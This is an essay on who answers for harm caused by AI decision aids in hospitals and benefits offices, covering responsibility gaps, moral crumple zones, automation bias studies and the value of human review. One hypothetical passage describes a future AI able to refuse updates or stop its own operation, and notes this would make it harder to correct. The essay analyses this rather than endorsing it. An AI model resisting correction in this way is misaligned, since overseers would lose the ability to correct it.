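Insurance is the easiest part to copy. A hospital could insure against harm from the chatbot, and the man would receive money for the injury to his wrists without anyone having to prove who was at fault. This wouldn't require treating the chatbot as a person, just as a driver's insurer doesn't treat the car as one. If premiums rose with the number of injuries, the hospital would also have a reason to choose safer software. But if the insurer pays promptly and asks few questions, the daughter may learn nothing new.

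Legal personhood would let an AI system own money, make contracts and be a defendant in court. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for damage they cause. The law can give personhood to nonhuman things, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person that same year. The river does not understand its duties, and two human representatives act and speak in its name.

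Legal personhood settles little by itself. A river can be a legal person, but somebody else has to speak and answer for it. A chatbot can produce sentences in court, but the court would still need the developer's records and engineers to find out whether those sentences were accurate.

Legal personhood might even leave victims worse off. A company could set up its chatbot as a separate legal person with a small bank account and direct every claim there. Once the account was empty, victims could collect nothing more, while the company kept the profits. Companies can already do something similar with an underfunded subsidiary, and lawmakers could respond in the same ways, by requiring a minimum fund or insurance, or by keeping the parent company liable. These measures all protect victims by making people or companies pay, and lawmakers could impose most of them without making the chatbot a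 person.

Compensation is only one of the things the daughter might want.

| What she may want | Insurance | An AI system with legal personhood and money | The hospital or the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the injury | Yes, up to the limit of the policy | Yes, until the money runs out | Yes, if it is solvent |
| An explanation | No | A text that somebody else has to check | Yes, if it investigates |
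| An apology from a party to the wrong | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| A change that protects the next patient | Indirectly, through premiums | Only if it controls its own updates and use | Yes |
| A consequence that matters to whoever bears it | A higher premium for the hospital | No evidence of one at present | Yes, for its owners and officers |

A doctor who has nothing to pay with can still explain what she did, admit that it was wrong and change how she works, and someone can pay without doing any of these. Answering to the daughter means giving her an explanation she can dispute, from someone whose conduct may change as a result. A payment may be part of that, but it can also be a way of avoiding it, as when a settlement requires the daughter to keep quiet.

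### Would a more capable system be enough?

A hypothetical later system keeps a permanent record of what it has told people and remains the same system across updates. It accepts good objections, rejects bad ones, and applies each lesson on other wards. It also has a fund, changes its behavior when fines reduce the fund, and attends the review meeting through a screen.

Such a system would come close to meeting Bovens's definition. It could explain itself to a forum, the forum could question and judge it, and the judgement would have consequences that changed its conduct. Whether the fine hurt the system would matter less than one might think, because a fine doesn't hurt a company either. But fining a company hurts people connected with it, and there might be no such people behind this system's fund. The fine would then improve the system's conduct, which would help the next patient, although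 the daughter might still feel that nobody had lost anything because of what happened to her father.

It is harder to decide whether an AI system is answerable in Smith's sense. That depends on whether the suggestion reflected what the system took to be a reason, and better performance alone may not show whether a system takes anything to be a reason. Even Dorsch and Deroy don't treat the present answer as permanent, since they accept that AI systems may one day be capable of reflection and self-knowledge.

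To answer for its own conduct as a company does, an AI system would need some power over that conduct. It might have to be able to refuse an update that contradicted its commitments, spend its own money on repairs, or stop operating on a ward where it was doing harm. Each of these powers would make the system a better candidate for accountability but harder for the hospital to correct.

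## Who answers when someone follows a suggestion that was wrong?

The 22-year-old woman in the next cubicle didn't need a bed, but the screen showed "admit" and the doctor followed it. Suppose on her third day on the ward, her drip causes an infection that spreads to her blood. She stays in hospital for two more weeks and misses her final exams. When she asks who is to blame, the doctor says she followed a system the hospital had told her to use. The hospital's manager says the doctor signed the order. The company that made the model says its contract describes the output as advice.

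All of them may be telling the truth. If the software can't be held accountable for its suggestion either, it can look as if nobody is accountable.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that we can justly hold someone responsible only if she knew the facts surrounding her action and could freely choose between alternatives based on those facts. Philosophers call these the knowledge condition and the control condition.

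For ordinary machines, we can use the two conditions to decide whom to hold responsible. If a man burns down his house with a candle he was using normally, he is responsible because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because nobody who lights a candle expects that. Matthias thinks an operating manual lets us assign responsibility in the same way for more complicated devices. The operator learns from it what the machine will do, which gives her control over the machine, and she accepts responsibility by switching it on.

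No manual can fully describe how a machine that keeps learning will behave. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such systems learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, and that in a growing number of such cases nobody has enough control over the machine to be held responsible. He argues that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

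The argument is strongest for machines that go on learning while people use them. But a hospital can keep an admission model fixed and test it on thousands of patients before using it, to learn roughly how often it will be wrong, though not about whom. Matthias denies that this is enough, because a statistic can't rule out a particular error. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as statistics. A surgeon who knows that one patient in a hundred dies in a certain operation can't foresee which one will, and she still has to justify operating. Because she knows the rate, she is responsible for taking the risk, even if she isn't to blame for the death.

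### When a person makes the final decision

Matthias considered having a human expert check the machine's output, but dismissed the idea in a footnote. His example was a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. He thought nobody would need such machines if each one could have an expert to control it. Hospitals have since found many uses for systems that work alongside an expert, which weakens this objection. His better argument, elsewhere in the article, is that a person can't supervise a machine that has more information than she does or works too fast for her to follow.

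*An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no standard responsibility gap, because the doctor makes the final diagnosis and the AI's output is only one thing she considers. But it finds that neither condition for responsibility, knowledge or control, is fully met. Her knowledge is limited because she can't interpret an opaque output well enough to notice every faulty one or explain it properly to her patient. Her control is limited because mistakes other people made when collecting the data can enter her diagnosis. If she has met her duty of care and relied on the system because a regulator recommended it, she isn't responsible for the data or the system's development.

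Having a human make the decision therefore narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't always close it. The doctor controlled the order for the woman's bed. She could have examined the woman again or asked a colleague, and she has to answer for not doing so. But she couldn't tell from the screen that the model did badly with people the woman's age. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, one about knowledge and one about control. That distinction would be useful here, since most of the doctor's difficulty is with knowledge.

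### Four things that can go missing

Blame is only one thing the woman might look for. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Any of these gaps can occur without the others.

A culpability gap arises when several people contribute to an avoidable harm, but each has a good excuse. They might still be able to give the victim a full and honest explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly excuse themselves will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

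In a moral accountability gap, people can't make sense of what they did or explain it to each other. For example, a doctor may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because the system behind it is opaque. This can happen even when it is obvious who is to blame. A doctor might acknowledge that she followed a model's suggestion to admit a patient without reading the patient's notes, and still not know what in the notes led to the suggestion. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that doctors can use opaque models accountably without such explanations. That seems right about what the patient most needs explained, which is the doctor's decision to rely on the model in her case.

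Public accountability requires officials to explain themselves to a forum of the kind Bovens describes. Case workers who met citizens in person used to have much of the discretion in public agencies. Software has shifted that discretion to the IT experts who translate the law into code and to data analysts, many of them at private companies. In her work on automated welfare systems in the United States, Virginia Eubanks describes contractors who could not or would not disclose why their systems had made mistakes. If the woman's hospital is public, an elected committee might be unable to find out who chose the 50% threshold, even if the doctor has withheld nothing from her.

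An active responsibility gap exists when the people who should prevent a harm don't realise that this is their duty, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products make life more comfortable and that their side effects are not her concern. At the hospital, perhaps nobody thinks it is their job to check the model's results by age, which would be a failure even if no young patient was harmed.

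The distinctions are most useful to someone choosing a remedy. A compensation fund would pay the woman without telling her anything. A clearer display of the model's reasons might help the doctor explain the suggestion, but it wouldn't assign anyone to retest the model. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call faith in a single technical or legal fix "solutionism". They also argue that the problem is older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies have long divided decisions among so many people that none of them seems to blame, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

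### Is there a gap, and does it matter?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts those who have replied to Matthias by whether they accept that responsibility gaps exist and whether they find them worrying. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates any. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, report Tigard's point that people have always assigned responsibility in complicated situations. For example, a pet's owner has to answer for damage the pet does, even if she had no direct control over it and couldn't have foreseen the harm. Giubilini, in *It is not about AI, it is about humans*, suggests that talk of gaps in medicine reveals something about obligations clinicians already had. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024), also trace the problem to how we think about responsibility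 rather than to any advanced technology.

The pet comparison shows that a community can decide who has to pay and apologise. But a dog usually has one owner, whereas the admission model has a developer, a buyer and a user, and someone has to choose which of them has that duty. Paying for a bite also doesn't make the owner blameworthy. We could close the culpability gap only by giving up the idea that blame requires knowledge and control, and that would be a serious loss.

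Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but sees little reason to worry about them. Champagne (2025) reports in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that Königs thinks they can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. A manufacturer that skimped on testing is still blameworthy, however independently its product behaves, so it still has a reason to be careful. Champagne objects that responsibility is good and a gap is the lack of it, so anyone who admits that a gap exists has admitted a problem. This shows that a gap is a problem but not how large a problem, and Königs could reply that it is a small one. Champagne also has in mind robots whose particular decisions no manufacturer can influence, and the admission model is nothing like that.

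A more troubling objection is that people may not know what counts as careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise it against Simpson and Müller, who compare AI systems to bridges. When a bridge collapses although the engineers took all reasonable precautions, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technology allowed, both overall and for each person exposed to it. But engineers largely agree on which precautions are reasonable for a bridge, while lawyers still disagree about which are reasonable for AI. It is unclear, for example, whether the developer was careless not to count errors separately for patients in their twenties. Until there is a standard, the company can say it took every precaution anyone expected.

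Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. On his view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. If the driver said the death had nothing to do with him, he would be treating the child's parents with contempt. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

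Kiener imagines a self-driving car crash. Carol designed the car's software, which speeds the car up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that both people must answer for it, because one person's part in causing a harm doesn't excuse another's.

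This gives the woman several people to ask, and it explains why the manager can't just mention the doctor's signature and leave. But Smith, unlike Kiener, ties answerability to what a person judged or overlooked. A follower of Smith could say that the lorry driver owes the parents sympathy and information out of decency, without being responsible for the death. Kiener's view also allows very short answers. If the driver clearly wasn't at fault, he may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. The woman could hear that from an engineer, a tester, a regulator and a doctor and learn nothing about why she spent two weeks in hospital.

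Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, accept that opaque systems create responsibility gaps and that these cause serious moral problems. They propose that those involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they aren't strictly to blame for. When a hospital buys a model, for example, the developer could agree to investigate every wrong suggestion, and the hospital could promise to tell patients the findings. The weakness is that a company with good lawyers has little reason to volunteer, while a conscientious junior doctor may take on far more than her share.

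Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because important moral considerations conflict and nobody can balance them perfectly. A doctor who has one bed and two patients who need it may feel the burden of that decision for years. Passing the decision to a colleague would pass on the burden too. A machine would not feel it, so delegating the choice to one could spare everybody, provided that people accept the gap and don't look for someone to blame.

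This argument is most persuasive when the options are balanced and the public has agreed to the arrangement in advance. Even then, the benefit goes to the doctor, and the patient who didn't get the bed may still want to know how the machine chose. The argument doesn't apply to the 22-year-old woman. Sending her home would have been better for both her and whoever needed the bed, so keeping her was a mistake rather than a tragic choice.

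### Following one "admit" back

More detail makes it easier to say who should answer to the woman. Suppose the developer broke down its test results by age, found the same weakness with young adults as in the Dutch model, and put this in a technical appendix. The hospital's buyers read only the overall accuracy figure and switched the model on for all adults. The doctor saw the word "admit" and no warning about age.

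| | Developer | Hospital | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could they have known that "admit" was doubtful for her? | Yes, and they did | Yes, from the appendix or a test on local patients | Not from the screen, but perhaps by examining her again |
| Could they have prevented the admission? | Yes, by blocking the output for young adults | Yes, by limiting the model to older patients or warning staff | Yes, by deciding against it |
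| What do they owe her an explanation of? | Why the warning was in an appendix | Why it used the model for her age group | Why "admit" seemed a good reason in her case |
| Might they have to pay? | Yes, if the law treats the software as a defective product | Yes, as the doctor's employer or for its own negligence | Yes, if she was negligent, though an employer or insurer may cover it |

Someone is to blame in this case. The hospital seems the most blameworthy because it had the results broken down by age and could have protected every young patient at once. The developer is almost as blameworthy if it knew that buyers rarely read appendices. The doctor's share of the blame depends on how carefully she examined the woman.

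Small changes to the story would change who is to blame. If the developer never checked the model's performance by age, it didn't know about the problem but probably should have. If the model did well with young adults everywhere except at this hospital, only the hospital was in a position to find out. If the hospital had put a warning beside the word "admit" and the doctor ignored it, most of the blame is hers. For nobody to be at fault, the developer must have tested the model properly, the hospital must have introduced it carefully, and the doctor must have had good grounds for following it. That surely happens sometimes, but probably less often than people claim that nobody could have known.

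Under Kiener's causal condition, someone is not answerable for a harm if her contribution was only a backup that never came into play. Suppose the doctor had decided to admit the woman before she looked at the screen. The suggestion then changed nothing, so on Kiener's view the developer doesn't have to answer for the infection, even though it still hid the warning in the appendix. To settle this, the reviewers would have to find out what the doctor thought before she saw "admit", and unless she wrote it down, they would have to rely on her memory.

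Legal liability for compensation doesn't exactly match blame. Bleher and Braun explain that in German hospitals, the head physician is legally responsible for a department, and the management for staff and equipment. Depending on the contracts, the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may be responsible for a bad outcome, and a patient can sue the attending physician personally for malpractice. The European Union's 2024 directive on defective products, which also covers software, lets an injured person claim against a manufacturer without proving carelessness, but the person must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury.

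Bleher and Braun call this spread of possible answers a diffusion of responsibility, and they think gaps appear when institutions manage it badly. In the worst case, everyone acts like bystanders at an accident, each assuming that somebody else will help. In 2004, Matthias worried that nobody had enough control, but his emphasis had changed by the time he spoke to The Irish Times (2023). He said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. A company that can ignore the rules has plenty of control but escapes the consequences, which is more a problem for regulators than for philosophers.

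### Why the nearest person gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described another way blame can be misplaced. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had relied on automation for most of their flying and suddenly had to fly manually without reliable speed readings.

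The doctor is similarly exposed to blame. The woman has met her, the doctor's name is on the order, and her department can call her to a meeting the next day, while getting an engineer from the developer to attend might take months. These facts don't show how much the doctor could have done to prevent the mistake. But not everyone who is blamed for following a machine is in a crumple zone. If the doctor never looked at the woman's notes, she deserves blame, and talking about crumple zones would only excuse her.

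A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can arise from the same facts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's warning that when people can't find anyone who deserves blame, they may look for a scapegoat.

Several experiments have examined whether people direct their judgements at the human they can see. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 157 people chose university courses with a simulated human adviser. In half of the conditions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. Some participants also saw an AI assistant that caught such mistakes, either when the adviser asked it to check or by monitoring the session automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable. People who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again,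 but they did not trust the AI assistant more for correcting it.

In a medical follow-up by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), 166 people imagined being patients and watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. When the researchers combined the results of this experiment and the earlier one, mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human expert that the experiments shared, while trust in the AI system changed comparatively little. In the medical experiment, people rated the technician as more expert when the AI system monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or asked it for help. Patients may therefore not think much better of a doctor who openly consults an AI system.

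Neither experiment measured blame, and the AI system was right every time. Trusting the human less was also reasonable, since the human had made the mistake. To test Elish's idea directly, researchers would need an AI system that misleads a careful expert.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than a thousand American adults to act as jurors and judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality and the radiologist had rejected its finding than if the system had missed it too. But a system that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection compared with using no system. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the system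 was wrong. Participants read short scenarios and judged alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, so the size of these effects in court is uncertain.

If real jurors think this way, a doctor has a reason to follow the system's suggestion to admit that has nothing to do with her patient. If she sends the woman home and the woman collapses, the records will show that the doctor overruled the system. If she admits the woman and the drip causes an infection, many people will blame bad luck. Jurors would then be encouraging doctors to give up the independent judgement that jurors hold them responsible for.

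### Whoever signs

Courts and professions often avoid these difficulties by holding whoever signs a decision responsible for it. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on the use of AI in the courts. It allows judges to use an AI system's results only for reference and bars the system from deciding cases in their place. Judges still make the ruling and bear responsibility for it.

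American federal courts reach a similar result for lawyers. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, a lawyer used his firm's AI tool to prepare a filing that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each because they had signed the filing without checking the citations.

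In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from the same year, the judge doubted that fines were enough to stop lawyers from filing invented citations. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. Courts have continued to sanction lawyers for such citations in 2026.

In *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025) defend a similar principle for research. They argue that a researcher who leaves part of the work to AI is no less responsible for mistakes in the final product, but that those who designed, marketed and sold the technology may sometimes share the responsibility. The sanctions in Wyoming and Alabama fell only on lawyers. A company that sold a law firm a tool by promising reliable citations would also bear some responsibility, but that isn't for a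 judge to settle when deciding whether to punish the people who signed a filing.

The signature rule is fair to lawyers because they usually meet both of Matthias's conditions. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, and she can refuse to sign until she has. The doctor can examine her patient again, but she cannot look up whether "admit" is right. If the hospital applies the lawyers' rule to her, it will always be able to tell an injured patient who is responsible, and it will have less reason to read the appendix.

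## When is a person's approval more than a formality?

A signature on an order proves that someone approved it, but not that they looked for a mistake, would have recognised one, or could have refused. A hospital that requires a doctor to approve an AI's suggestion to admit a patient expects her to stop at least some of the wrong suggestions. Psychologists have been testing since the 1990s how often people in her position stop such errors.

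### What people miss and what they follow

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In an omission error, someone fails to notice a problem because the system did not report it. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong suggestion without checking it, or despite evidence that contradicts it. A doctor makes an omission error if she overlooks a very sick man because the model did not flag him, and a commission error if she admits the 22-year-old woman because the screen shows "admit".

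Skitka tested 80 students on simulated flights. All had gauges and a map, and half also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did.

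These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at around 82% when it was 94%. It seems that people can know a system makes mistakes and still stop looking for them. Even so, the aid was worth having, because the students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the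 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a clinic would probably soon stop using a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations.

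Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score covers all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones.

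The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from not receiving good advice rather than from following bad advice. Physicians without AI might also have scored about 73%. Either way, the result is discouraging for a hospital that relies on its doctors to filter out errors, because these doctors had the training, were free to ignore the output, and still let many of the errors through.

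### Does it help to hold people accountable?

If people stop looking because the machine seems to be doing it for them, expecting to justify the result might make them look again. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a similar flight task. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. What people have to answer for matters, because a department that questions its doctors about waiting times, but never about wrong admissions, holds them accountable for something that careful checking makes worse.

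The result was less clear with professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they reanalyzed the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, except when the students were held accountable.

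So accountability can reduce the bias, but a hospital can't assume that a line in a job description will be enough. Direct contact with the person who will complain may work better. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) report on 2023 interviews with 27 people in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses. These workers said drafting was rarely the hard part. They put their effort into checking AI drafts, finding real sources for them and deciding what not to delegate, because they would have to defend the result to a client. The interviews don't show how many errors this caught.

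Another approach is to change what the reviewer sees. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The light directs doctors' attention to the recommendations where checking is most likely to help. But if the three other models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

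### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer also has to be good enough at the task to notice a mistake, and working with AI may slowly make her worse at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps but used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

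The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the later patients were somewhat younger and more of them were men. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, though other differences between the patients could have contributed. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

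A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but some of them did far fewer examinations in that period than others. When the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the rate was about the same as before the software.

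The results of the two studies are closer than their headlines suggest. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were 0.69 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate loss remains possible. The settings also differed, because the Polish doctors kept switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it entirely. Loss of skill is therefore a risk worth measuring but not yet an established effect. A hospital could measure it by having doctors judge some cases without the suggestion, which would also keep them in practice.

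### When checking adds mistakes

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose a benefits office has a system that suggests whether to pay or refuse each of 200 claims, and 4 of its suggestions are wrong. An official reviews them all and catches 2 of the 4 errors, which is good work when only one suggestion in fifty is wrong. But she also wrongly overrules 2% of the 196 correct suggestions, or about 4, so her review raises the total number of errors from 4 to about 6.

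She has done nothing unreasonable. Correct suggestions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of mistaken refusals outweighs a high rate of catches. Review reduces the number of errors only if

(share of wrong suggestions caught) × (number wrong) > (share of correct suggestions overruled) × (number correct).

If she caught half the errors, she could overrule at most about 1% of the correct suggestions and still break even. The same official would be very useful if the system were worse or if she reviewed only part of the work. In the last row of the table, she reviews only the 20 claims that the system suggests refusing, which include 3 of its 4 errors.

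| What she reviews | Errors before review | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 claims, with a system that errs in 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| All 200 claims, with a system that errs in 20 | 20 | 10 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| Only the 20 suggested refusals | 4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Counting errors also treats them as equally bad, which they rarely are. Wrongly refusing a family the money it needs for rent may be far worse than paying someone who wasn't entitled. In the first row, review is worthwhile if each error the official catches does more than about twice the harm of each one she adds.

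Her work can have a benefit that the table leaves out. If she notices that the system misreads every claim from parents who share custody, the office can prevent the same error in thousands of future claims. She might also phone a claimant and learn something that isn't in the data. But an official who clicks through 200 suggestions without speaking to anybody will rarely discover such things, and the office could look for patterns of error by testing a sample.

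### A right to a good machine decision?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to have a human decide one's case when the state acts. The grounds are the accuracy of decisions across the population, the person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the idea that the state should reason about each person individually, and harmful effects on others. Where machine decisions raise problems of due process, privacy or discrimination, he thinks a better remedy is usually a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

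The accuracy argument is easiest to see in the benefits office, where a claimant who exercised a right to have an official approve every suggestion would get a process with 6 errors instead of 4. Human discretion can also bring back the unfairness that people hoped to avoid. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score and could depart from it. For identical scores, the judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways. They did not have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when economists later analysed many cases together.

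People don't always give reasons for their decisions. An official who signs a refusal of a benefit may send the claimant a standard letter that doesn't explain it, while with a simple scoring rule she could see exactly which entry led to the refusal.

Huq's proposal depends on what "well-calibrated" includes. In the narrow statistical sense, a risk model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the claims it gives a 30% chance of containing an error do contain one. This standard is too weak to protect anyone, because a useless model that gave every claim the same average risk would meet it. A model that relied on nationality could also meet it. If officials had investigated foreign parents more often in the past, their records would show more errors by foreign parents, and a model that matched those records would look accurate. Huq means his right to address due process and discrimination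 as well, but then somebody has to decide what information the model may use and what it should predict.

His argument is most persuasive against review that adds little more than a signature, and less persuasive where the reviewer can find out things the system can't. An official who phones the claimant is working from different evidence, so she can do more than repeat the model's work less accurately. Enforcing the right to a well-calibrated decision also requires someone who can test the model, which a single claimant would find much harder than asking an official to look at her file.

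### What real approval requires

Approval makes a difference only if the reviewer might well have refused a wrong suggestion. To do so, she needs time to examine the suggestion, information that helps her judge whether it is wrong, the competence to recognise a mistake, and the power to refuse without penalty.

Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, set similar requirements for doctors: enough information about the system and its output, the skills to fit that output into a clinical decision, and the freedom to deviate from it in justified cases. They value a doctor's freedom only because it serves the patient, so something that serves the patient better may justifiably restrict it. This is close to Huq's standard, but Funer and Wiesing think doctors still need this freedom, given the present limits of AI tools.

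Time is the condition that an institution can most easily remove without anyone deciding to. An official who has to clear 300 claims in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. She may be able to confirm in that time that the form is complete, but she is unlikely to notice that the system has misunderstood it.

The information has to concern how the suggestion could be wrong. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she can't see. She has only a system's output, which gives the percentage chance that the animal is a dog. The system has a high success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. Babushkina argues that deciding responsibly requires evaluating the reasons for believing the output. The percentage gives the adopter no reasons to evaluate. Seeing the photograph or being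 told about the snow would help.

However, a longer explanation does not always give a person more information. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal et al. (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. He also cites Kim et al. (2025), who found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. A link to the payslip the system read would therefore probably help the official more than a paragraph about why the claim looked risky.

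To be competent, the official has to know the rules on shared custody and which claims the system tends to get wrong, so a professional title is not enough. She has the power to refuse only if her refusal changes the outcome, which it doesn't if a supervisor routinely restores the suggestions she rejects.

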